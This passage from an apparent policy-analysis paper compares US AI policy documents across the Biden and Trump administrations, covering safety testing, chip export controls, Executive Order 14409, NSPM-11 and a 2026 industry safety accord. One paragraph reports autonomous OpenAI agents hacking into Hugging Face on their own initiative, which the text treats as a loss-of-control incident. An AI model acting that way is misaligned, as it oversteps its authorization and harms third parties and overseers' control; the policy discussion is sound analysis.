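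That explanation could account for why the memorandum gives agencies so many tasks on weapons, but it does not explain how often each document mentions foreign rivals. The Action Plan mentions competitors and adversaries two and a half times as often as the memorandum, relative to length, although one would expect national security staff to write more about them than a science office does.

Both handovers changed the party as well as the president, so we can't tell from them which change mattered. The 2025 handover also brought back some officials from the first Trump administration. Vought returned to the Office of Management and Budget, and Kratsios returned to the White House (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025).

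The 2020 and 2025 documents share a suspicion of regulation but differ in the risks they emphasize. The 2020 documents discuss public trust at length and never mention biological weapons, while the Action Plan calls for testing AI models for weapons risks and barely mentions trust. Either the returning officials had changed their priorities while out of office, or new colleagues and new technology had changed the agenda.

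### Different ends or different beliefs about means

Two administrations with the same goal can write opposite rules if they disagree about the chance of an accident. Suppose both care only about the length of the American lead, and both think a compulsory safety test would delay new models by a month. Officials in one administration believe that, without the test, there is a 10% chance of an accident that would set American companies back 20 months. That is an expected loss of two months, so they think the test would save a month overall. Officials in the other administration put the chance at 2%. Their expected loss is 0.4 months, so they think the test would lose more time than it saves.

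The two administrations differ only in their beliefs about how to reach the same goal, but the first would write a document full of safety provisions, and a researcher coding it might conclude that the first valued safety more. By contrast, officials who valued safety for its own sake might order the test even if they expected it to shorten the lead.

Biden's advisers publicly argued that testing protects a lead. Jake Sullivan said safety would help the country move faster, and Ben Buchanan said much the same. Vice President JD Vance took the opposite view in Paris in February 2025, when he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He added that building power plants and chip factories would win it. Taken literally, this is a claim about how to win, and it doesn't show how much Vance would care about safety if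 he thought it helped the country win.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri disputes the three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that going faster without them makes a country more secure. The paper points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

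That figure weakens the race argument less than Abiri suggests. If a lead is short and fragile, an official who wants to keep it may have more reason to fear a month's delay. The figure is also a problem for Biden, who was counting on the lead to last long enough for the United States to shape other countries' safeguards.

Abiri is more convincing about the burden of rules. The Commerce Department expected Biden's reporting rule to take companies so little time that it could hardly have ended the country's lead. Trump's officials had a better argument if they meant that reporting would lead to heavier regulation, but they published no estimate of that burden either.

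### The handover of 2021

Biden left in place Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership and his 2020 order on agencies' use of AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy*, written before the 2024 election, found "substantial and surprising overlap" between the two administrations and said that Biden had often expanded what Trump began. In May 2021, for example, Biden's science office launched the website ai.gov to inform the public about federal work on trustworthy AI.

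The two administrations' policies also overlapped on China. In October 2022 Biden restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and the means of making them. He used a legal tool the Trump administration had first used against the Chinese technology company Huawei.

The same month, the science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had no legal force. Its five principles cover safe and effective systems, discrimination by algorithms, privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. Trump's officials had warned about several of these problems in 2020, mostly because they would reduce public trust in AI. Biden's officials described protection from them as a right.

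The *Blueprint* came out eight weeks before ChatGPT, so the chatbot can't explain its emphasis on rights, and turnover is the more likely cause. None of the *Blueprint*'s five principles is about weapons. Biden's detailed provisions on weapons came a year later, when technology and updating could both have played a part. ChatGPT was probably not the only reason for them, since some of the White House meetings that led to the 2023 order took place before ChatGPT's release, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

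The 2021 handover shows that AI orders can survive a change of party. But it isn't a fair comparison with 2025, because Trump's first-term orders put no duties on AI companies, while Biden's later order included a reporting requirement.

### The handover of 2025

The best evidence that the 2025 policy shift came from the change of president is that Trump announced its main element more than a year in advance. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). Biden had signed the order only weeks earlier, and Fortune (2024) also dates Trump's first hints to soon afterward. Developments in AI during 2024 therefore can't explain the promise.

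The Republican Party (2024) adopted the pledge in its platform of 8 July. The platform has two sentences on AI, under "Champion Innovation", between the passages on cryptocurrency and space. AI is not among its twenty main promises. Republicans complained that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

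The White House reused parts of this wording almost unchanged. In January 2025 Trump listed "human flourishing" first among the purposes of AI dominance, and the White House described its approach as "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". It also said Trump was "fulfilling his promise" by revoking Biden's order.

The platform explains only part of the change, because its AI paragraph mentions neither dominance nor China. Republicans wrote about "leading the World in Emerging Industries", which would count as leadership under the coding rules, and used "dominant" for energy production. Trump's later use of "dominance" for AI may partly reflect this habit of speech and does not necessarily mean that he had reassessed America's rivals. The platform also contains no opinion on whether AI could help someone make a weapon.

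Much of the new policy was predictable from the election result. Within days of the election, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told The Washington Times that he expected Trump to replace Biden's order, put more emphasis on an advantage over China, connect AI policy with energy, and resist "woke AI". All of this happened in 2025. Thierer was reasoning from who had won and not from any new discovery about AI, so his success supports the view that the policy changed because of the change of president.

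Vance's speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 shows how the new officials wanted other governments to see the change. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the organizers had conceived the summit as a place to discuss safety. Vance began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety and was "here to talk about AI opportunity".

Vance dismissed safety as a reason to regulate American companies, but he treated threats from abroad as serious. According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that hostile governments had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies. He promised to block such efforts "full stop". A coder should record these threats as misuse by foreign governments.

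The law firm King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025) drew a similar distinction three days after the speech. It described the January orders as a rollback but "not complete deregulation" and suggested that the coming action plan might still lead to guidance in areas such as national security.

### What survived

Several of Biden's safety measures reappeared in the 2025 documents in some form:

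| Subject | Under Biden | In the 2025 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office | AI Safety Institute, the main contact for developers | The same office under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Voluntary for companies; at least two models within 180 days | Voluntary for companies; no minimum number or deadline |
| Screening of DNA orders | Recipients of federal life-science funding must use suppliers that screen | Recommended for every institution with federal research funding, with enforcement |
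| Agencies' own high-impact AI | Compulsory precautions | Compulsory precautions |
| Model behavior without human direction | On the list of subjects for testing | Not on the list |
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Compulsory | Dropped |

The surviving measures mostly apply to the government or to people who take its money. The reporting duty, which Trump dropped, applied to AI companies whether or not they wanted federal funds. This pattern fits a disagreement about means, in which officials in both administrations wanted to know whether AI could help someone build a weapon, but Trump's officials did not want to compel companies to tell them.

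The burden on companies can't explain the difference in how discrimination was treated. Trump's officials wanted to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion even from a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. On this issue, the two administrations probably wanted different things.

Some of the continuity may reflect the work of permanent staff more than the new president's wishes. In July 2024 John Beieler, the intelligence agencies' AI chief, told The Washington Times that those agencies were looking for common approaches that would hold up under the next administration. However, inertia does not explain the DNA provision well, because Trump's officials wrote a new, stricter version.

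Trump kept the council of chief AI officers that Biden set up in 2024 to coordinate agencies, but its focus changed. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that the council mainly coordinated responsible use under Biden, while under Trump it concentrates on putting AI into operation, with risk management as a supporting safeguard.

They connect this with a change in personnel. They count 89% of the nine members under Trump as having come from another government job, compared with 19% under Biden. But they coded Biden's members by the job each held before joining the council and Trump's by the job each holds now. Since nearly all the current members are officials, part of the gap may come from the method. The change in the council's instructions is better evidence than these figures.

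### A reversal or a shared goal?

Some critics of Biden and some supporters of Trump see a reversal. Pirate Wires said that "safety always came first" in Biden's approach and that he was slow to make policy to secure the American lead. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's Paris speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style, risk-averse regulation.

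The rival view is that both parties put American primacy first. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the election, argued that both candidates "will pursue US tech dominance but differ on the means to achieve it". It predicted that they would agree on the "central need for US supremacy in national security" and that "talk of safety may give way to talk of security" whichever candidate won.

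Biden restricted China's access to chips a year before he signed his main order on AI safety, so safety did not always come first under him. In 2024 he also made leadership the first objective of his national security memorandum. Critics can fairly reply that he did not issue an order to speed up data centers until his last week in office.

Chatham House was right that both sides wanted to stay ahead, but it used "dominance" and "lead" interchangeably, and Biden's documents support only the weaker aim of a lead. Its prediction about safety and security came true in at least one respect, since Trump's officials removed "Safety" from the testing office's name, though there is no way to check whether Kamala Harris would have done something similar.

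Stanford HAI found both a "notable shift" and "continuity on several priorities" in the Action Plan. Both are accurate, but about different subjects. Trump reversed Biden's policy on company reporting and discrimination, but kept much of Biden's policy on weapons tests and DNA screening.

### Accounts from the people who wrote the documents

Buchanan, who worked on Biden's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum, denied any conflict between their aims. Ball told Statecraft that Trump's objective with his plan was to "achieve American AI dominance", adding, "That's it. Period." He also called the plan a replacement for Biden's 2023 order.

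Ball's account suggests two ways an election can change a document. The first is through the selection of officials. White House personnel staff interviewed job candidates to see whether they would carry out the president's agenda. Ball said the staff wanted to know whether a candidate could predict Trump's position on a subject the two had never discussed. An official chosen this way might write what the president would want without being told to.

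A new official also brings ideas to the job. Ball said that he had done most of the research for the plan before he joined the White House, because staff there have little time to develop policy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that he published his proposals shortly after the 2024 election and would have offered much the same ones if Harris had won. His White House job, however, depended on Trump's victory. Some of the plan's safety provisions may therefore reflect who drafted it as much as what Trump wanted.

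The agencies also had some influence. By late April 2025, Ball had a draft that was about three-quarters the same as the final version, and he spent most of the time until July discussing it with them. He showed most agencies only the parts that concerned them, so that officials could not object to the whole strategy. He said in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, that some items that looked difficult from outside were easy to agree on because the agency already cared about the subject. He did not name those items, but an agency that had worked on weapons tests under Biden would have had reason to defend the tests.

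Ball also claimed that Republicans are better placed than Democrats to take catastrophic risk seriously. He told Statecraft that Democrats need "a story about why biorisk is a problem for the teachers unions" and other interest groups. Biden's 2023 order provides only limited support for this claim. It has separate sections for workers, consumers and civil rights, but its safety section contains no such appeal to interest groups and has three times as many provisions on catastrophic misuse as Ball's plan.

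Both men were defending their own work, and Ball left the government on good terms, so support from an opponent would be more persuasive. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, called the plan "a broadly accelerationist document framed in terms of beating China" but praised its investment in evaluations. He also said that Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed it. If so, the two administrations were closer on some subjects than their public statements suggest, but Labenz did not say which parts of the plan Sullivan liked.

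Ball told Frazier and colleagues that politicians fall back on the race with China because they "can't agree on anything else", and that Democrats had done the same. Trump's supporters included technology investors who wanted fewer rules and conservatives who distrusted the large technology companies, and both groups could support beating a foreign rival. Language about the race with China may therefore reflect what a divided coalition could accept, and coding it as a direct measure of what officials wanted most will probably overstate how much they cared about the race.

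## What changed under the same president

Comparing documents signed by the same president rules out a change of president as the reason they differ, though new advisers, lobbying, an approaching election or a new AI model could still explain the difference. Such comparisons are possible between Trump's two terms, within Biden's last fifteen months in office, and between Trump's policy before and after the spring of 2026. The last is the most informative because the same administration was in office throughout and the documents are only months apart.

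### Trump's two terms

Between 2020 and 2025 Trump changed the stated goal from leadership to dominance, mostly stopped citing public trust as a reason for safeguards, and began to call for tests of whether AI could help someone build a weapon. The people shaping the policy had largely changed in the meantime. David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the Action Plan's introduction with Michael Kratsios, had not served in the first administration, and neither had Dean Ball, who drafted the plan. The technology had changed even more, since Trump's last first-term order on AI came out two years before ChatGPT.

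Kratsios and Russell Vought are more useful for this comparison because they served in both terms. Kratsios was already talking about an AI race in 2019, six years before he signed the Action Plan's introduction. By 2025, officials had begun putting such language into official documents, perhaps because more of their colleagues agreed with it or because they had a different audience in mind.

The wording of the policy on agencies' own use of AI changed more than the policy itself. Vought was already warning about the American lead in 2020, and in 2025 he still required agencies to stop using AI that was too risky, much as Trump's 2020 order had.

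The weapons tests are the most likely case of officials changing their minds. In 2020, Vought's office had set highly capable AI aside as theoretical, but by July 2025 Kratsios and his colleagues thought AI might soon pose new national security risks. ChatGPT and its successors are an obvious reason. But the returning officials also inherited an office that was already testing models, and agencies that had worked on the subject for Biden. They could have kept that work going without changing their minds, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

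DeepSeek explains less of the 2025 shift than its timing suggests. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a model that anyone could download and that rivaled some of the best American ones. Trump signed his order on dominance three days later, but he had promised in 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and American technology shares did not plunge over DeepSeek until 27 January. DeepSeek is more likely to have influenced the Action Plan, which officials were still drafting in the spring. The plan praises American open models and proposes checking Chinese models for propaganda, as one would expect from officials worried about a popular Chinese open model.

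### Biden's move toward data centers

In his October 2023 order, Biden treated computing power mainly as a sign that a model might be dangerous. In the 2024 memorandum and the infrastructure order of January 2025, he treated it as something the country needed more of. By January 2025 he had also begun to describe AI as a race in his documents, which he had not done in the 2023 order.

A change of staff is a poor explanation for the shift, since Jake Sullivan remained national security adviser throughout and Ben Buchanan said the same people wrote the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum. The release of ChatGPT is also a poor explanation, because it came before all three documents. DeepSeek released a strong earlier model, V3, in late December 2024, too late to have prompted a detailed order that Biden signed less than three weeks later.

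Part of the shift was planned, because Biden's 2023 order called for the national security memorandum, and that later document was likely from the start to say more about rivals. The infrastructure order is harder to explain this way, since the 2023 order did not call for a program to lease federal land to data center companies. Biden's officials probably concluded during 2024 that electricity and permits could limit American AI as much as a shortage of talent could. If so, they had changed their minds about what leadership in AI required, rather than about how dangerous AI was.

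Lobbying may also have contributed, since AI companies wanted land and electricity. But if the companies had set the terms, they probably wouldn't have asked for the conditions on clean power and model testing that Biden attached. The election explains the date better than these other factors, because after November 2024 Biden's staff had about ten weeks to finish whatever they wanted to leave in place.

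Biden put more emphasis on competition without giving up safety provisions. The number of provisions on catastrophic misuse rose slightly between the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum, so a single scale from safety to competition would wrongly show him moving away from safety.

### The order Trump shelved in May 2026

In 2026 Trump's policy on frontier models changed much faster. The chronology below draws mainly on *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

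| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The Defense Department begins a legal and political fight with Anthropic |
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities |
| 5 May | News outlets report that Google, Microsoft and xAI will let the government test models before release |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an order on advanced AI |
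| 2 June | Trump signs a revised version, Executive Order 14409 |
| 5 June | Trump signs the national security memorandum NSPM-11 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to two Anthropic models |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 4 August | AI companies review a voluntary testing framework with the White House |
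| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord with Trump |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set the first deadlines under the accord |

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, handled the May agreements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted similar testing under Biden, so voluntary testing before release was common among the leading companies before Trump signed anything about it in 2026.

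Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, although several companies had planned to send executives. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He also said the order "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

Accounts of what changed in the next 12 days differ, but they are compatible if most of the wording stayed the same and the length of government access to new models changed. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) uses the same words about the shelved draft. Others reported a large concession. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the signed version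 gave the government 30 days of access to a new model, down from 90 in the earlier version. If both accounts are right, a coder measuring share of text would find almost no difference between the two versions, even though they gave the government very different amounts of time.

Lobbying can explain a cut of two-thirds in less than two weeks, while a new technology is unlikely to. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) says the first draft collapsed because industry complained about overregulation. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks secured the 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Sacks had left the White House by then. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, also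 reports that the draft failed after Sacks raised concerns.

The reports about Sacks rest on unnamed sources, who may have wanted to exaggerate or play down his part. Axios also reported that Trump was not keen on the draft. Sacks's departure may have helped a stricter draft get as far as it did, but his intervention suggests that he could still influence the result from outside the White House.

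The most plausible explanation is that Mythos gave officials a reason to write an order, and pressure from Sacks and the industry made it more lenient. The timing supports the first part, since officials had a draft ready within two months of the Mythos announcement.

Trump's remark about the lead is unusually direct evidence of a preference, because he gave it as his reason for rejecting a specific draft. The remark is also a little puzzling, because the draft's scheme was voluntary and need not have slowed anyone down. Either Trump expected companies to feel they had to join, or he was talking partly to an industry that disliked the draft.

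### What Executive Order 14409 does

The signed order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills three pages. Trump gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
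2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

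In the third step, the order places 30 days of assessment before a model's release to trusted partners, who would then have it before everyone else. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month. News coverage often simplified this step. For example, Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described it as 30 days of assessment before release.

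The definition of a covered model depended only on cyber capabilities. A model that gave excellent advice on making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Developers could still show such a model to CAISI under their separate agreements, but the new order gave them no further reason to do so.

Most of the order's other instructions concern defense against hackers. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. Homeland Security had to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

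The order mentions "global AI dominance" once, never mentions "safety", and uses "risk" only in "insider-risk". It has three provisions that meet the counting rule for catastrophic misuse (the benchmark, the access scheme and the instruction to prosecutors), while the Action Plan had four. Trump's policy on misuse became narrower, because all three of the order's provisions concern cyberattacks, while the plan's four also covered biological weapons. It also became firmer, because two of the three have a deadline and none of the plan's did.

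Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Despite its reputation, this is a rule for interpreting the order and does not ban licensing. It does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Trump ruled out a Food and Drug Administration for AI while building much of what such an agency would need. It considers the benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order. Its point about measurement is sound, because Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in for danger, while Trump's officials were to measure an ability directly. But they were to measure only one kind of ability, and Biden's order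 made reporting compulsory.

### The memorandum and the dispute with Anthropic

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. He told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

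The White House memorandum's most distinctive provision concerns control over suppliers. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system they depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, to the extent the law allows. They may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

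Trump did not name a company, but the dispute with Anthropic is the most likely reason for these clauses. The Center for American Progress traces the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for classified systems. The administration then went to court to defend its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". The timing is consistent with officials changing their views in response, since they had four months to learn how much trouble a supplier with its own conditions could cause. They learned about their dependence on companies rather than the danger of AI. A coder should therefore not classify the supplier clauses under loss of control, even though the memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable, and controllable".

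NSPM-11 does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, or the use of AI in cyberattacks, so it has no provisions on catastrophic misuse, compared with 13 in Biden's memorandum. Its classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain some. NSPM-11 also rescinded the "associated guidance" under Biden's memorandum, presumably including the companion framework and its nine prohibited uses. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

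EPIC's headline is fair about the list of bans, but the memorandum still requires other precautions. Trump ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security work and a yearly review of the rules on autonomous weapons. He also told officials to write a new policy on governing AI within 90 days, consistent with Vought's M-25-21 where appropriate. How much protection was lost depends on that policy.

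### From voluntary access to held-back models

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public temporarily lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities the government knew. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

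Critics concluded that the voluntary scheme was not voluntary in practice. On the day OpenAI limited its launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion and considered the export controls a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The claim of contradiction goes too far legally, since section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes. The point about pressure is much stronger, because a company that had just watched a rival's models disappear from the market had good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit a launch.

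Worry about what the new models could do explains both the export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 more simply than hostility toward Anthropic does. Hostility could explain the export controls, and the Center for American Progress mentions "bad blood" between the company and the administration, but it accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Retaliation is less likely to be the whole explanation because OpenAI also faced a delay, even though it had signed a contract for classified work with the Defense Department.

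The framework that Trump ordered in June was due on 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August companies went to the White House to review what Forlini (2026) called the "current draft", which suggests that the text was not quite final. The companies there agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

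Outsiders therefore cannot code the most important document the June order produced, which might set strict conditions for release or do little more than repeat the order. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described the administration as shaping the industry through decisions about individual companies, without clear rules. Researchers who rely on published texts will underestimate how much the government intervened in 2026.

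### A turn to caution, or competition with a cyber defense

Cameron's headline described the June order as a drastic shift in the administration's stance. RANE also saw a shift, and warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. If RANE is right, officials accepted a risk to the American lead in AI for the sake of security, the reverse of what Trump said in May he wanted.

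Trump's officials presented the order as a continuation of existing policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation" among its purposes. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, places the order below a statement that the country is in a race for "global dominance". In NSPM-11, Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which comes close to the definition of dominance without using the word. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as an effort to speed up adoption while protecting AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

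The June 2026 texts fit the second reading better. They contain a cyber defense program that Trump's earlier documents lacked, but helping a rural hospital fix its software takes nothing away from AI companies. Trump justified the program as a way to strengthen the American lead, and he had rejected a longer review to protect that lead.

The delays are harder to reconcile with a pure competition policy. Export controls are an ordinary way to keep a powerful hacking tool from foreigners, which serves competition, but withholding a finished model from American customers for 12 days does not obviously help the United States compete. Just Security suggests another motive, advising readers to ask how the June order empowers both industry and the White House. For example, a company that cooperated could gain influential early customers, and the government gained a say in who got the best models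 first, which is useful to an administration whether or not it is worried about AI.

The September accord is better evidence that officials had begun to worry about a new kind of danger. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and to keep the models from hacking into technical systems. They also accepted outside evaluations and a board committee to review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

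A model that hacks on its own initiative is a form of loss of control, a subject missing from Trump's orders of 2025 and June 2026 and from the Action Plan. Autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this probably prompted the change. Duball credits the incident with starting the latest push for safety. The timing is consistent with officials revising their view of the risk, since the danger appeared in a White House document within months of a real case. Lobbying could also explain the change, because an agreement with no means of enforcement suited companies facing growing calls for regulation.

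Trump called the accord "morally binding" but still opposed federal legislation. He described the danger mostly as misuse, telling reporters that when people did not use the models for good, "we are going to nab them". At the same event Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the industry's leading advocates of slower development, said the companies had to make sure "we can win (the AI race) and win safely".

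On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, as far as the law allows, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal definition stayed the same. Keyword searches that extend past September 2026 will need both terms, and the new term does not by itself indicate a warning about machines more intelligent than people.

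In early December, federal policy on the most capable models still relied mainly on voluntary commitments, backed by powers that officials had shown they would use, such as export controls. On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors.

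## Checking the documents against what the government did

A president can call AI a race without giving anything up, but blocking a chip sale costs an American company revenue and may provoke the other country. A president who blocks one anyway probably cares about the goal. Economists call such evidence *revealed preference*. If a government turns down $600 million to keep chips from a rival, it valued keeping them away at least that much. If it takes the money, it either valued the goal less or didn't believe the sale would do much harm.

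Government actions are evidence of officials' priorities only if those officials had a real choice. Congress sets agency budgets, courts can block orders, and AI companies can refuse a voluntary test. A license approval is therefore better evidence of officials' priorities than a count of chips delivered, and a president's budget request is better evidence than the budget Congress passes.

### Race language and chip policy

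The main decisions on chips fit the race language unevenly:

| Date | Decision | Does it fit the documents? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden requires licenses for advanced chips bound for China | More competitive than his 2023 order |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the diffusion rule, which limits chip sales worldwide | Supports the race language of his last weeks, but weakly |
| April 2025 | Trump halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Supports |
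| May 2025 | Trump's officials withdraw the diffusion rule | Supports dominance through exports |
| July 2025 | Trump's officials let H20 sales resume | Contradicts |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump opens the way for sales of the stronger H200 | Contradicts the race language; dominance is arguable |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts Chinese access to chips in other countries | Supports, though under pressure from Congress |

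Controls on semiconductors began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Earlier restrictions had targeted particular firms, but the most important expansion, in October 2022, targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "decisive shift". Ranking Biden's goals from his 2023 order alone would underestimate how much he was willing to do to keep the United States ahead.

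The export controls were also less restrictive than they appeared. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the American limits, and DeepSeek used it for the V3 and R1 models. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024.

Biden's last major step was the diffusion rule of 15 January 2025. It let close allies buy AI chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule restricted sales to friendly governments, but Biden left office five days later, and companies did not have to comply until 15 May. His successor would have had to deal with the angry allies and lost sales, so the rule is weaker evidence of Biden's priorities than the 2022 controls are.

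Trump's officials withdrew the diffusion rule two days before that deadline. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), they complained that it would have burdened companies and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and promised to "maintain global AI dominance". The withdrawal fits the Action Plan's idea of dominance, in which other countries build on American technology. The bureau kept its hard line on China, warning the public on the same day about the consequences of letting American chips train and run Chinese models.

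### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made to meet the limits on exports to China. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock because of the new licensing requirement, as Jin and colleagues note. Trump's willingness to impose a heavy loss on one of the country's most valuable companies is good evidence that he took the rivalry with China seriously that spring.

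Three months later, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The reversal came in the same month as the Action Plan, which called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China.

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Three days later he signed his order against state AI laws, which he justified partly by the race with adversaries. A disclosure law in Colorado seems unlikely to endanger the US lead more than several hundred thousand H200s in Chinese data centers would.

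Commerce put the decision into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would deny such applications, but would now review them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists three conditions:

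- The sale must not reduce the chip production available to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must have tested the chip's performance and security.

The first condition puts American buyers ahead of sales to China, which is a clear ranking. The third brings foreign-made chips through the United States, where a new 25% import duty would presumably apply before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy* (2026). The duty would give the government its share of the proceeds.

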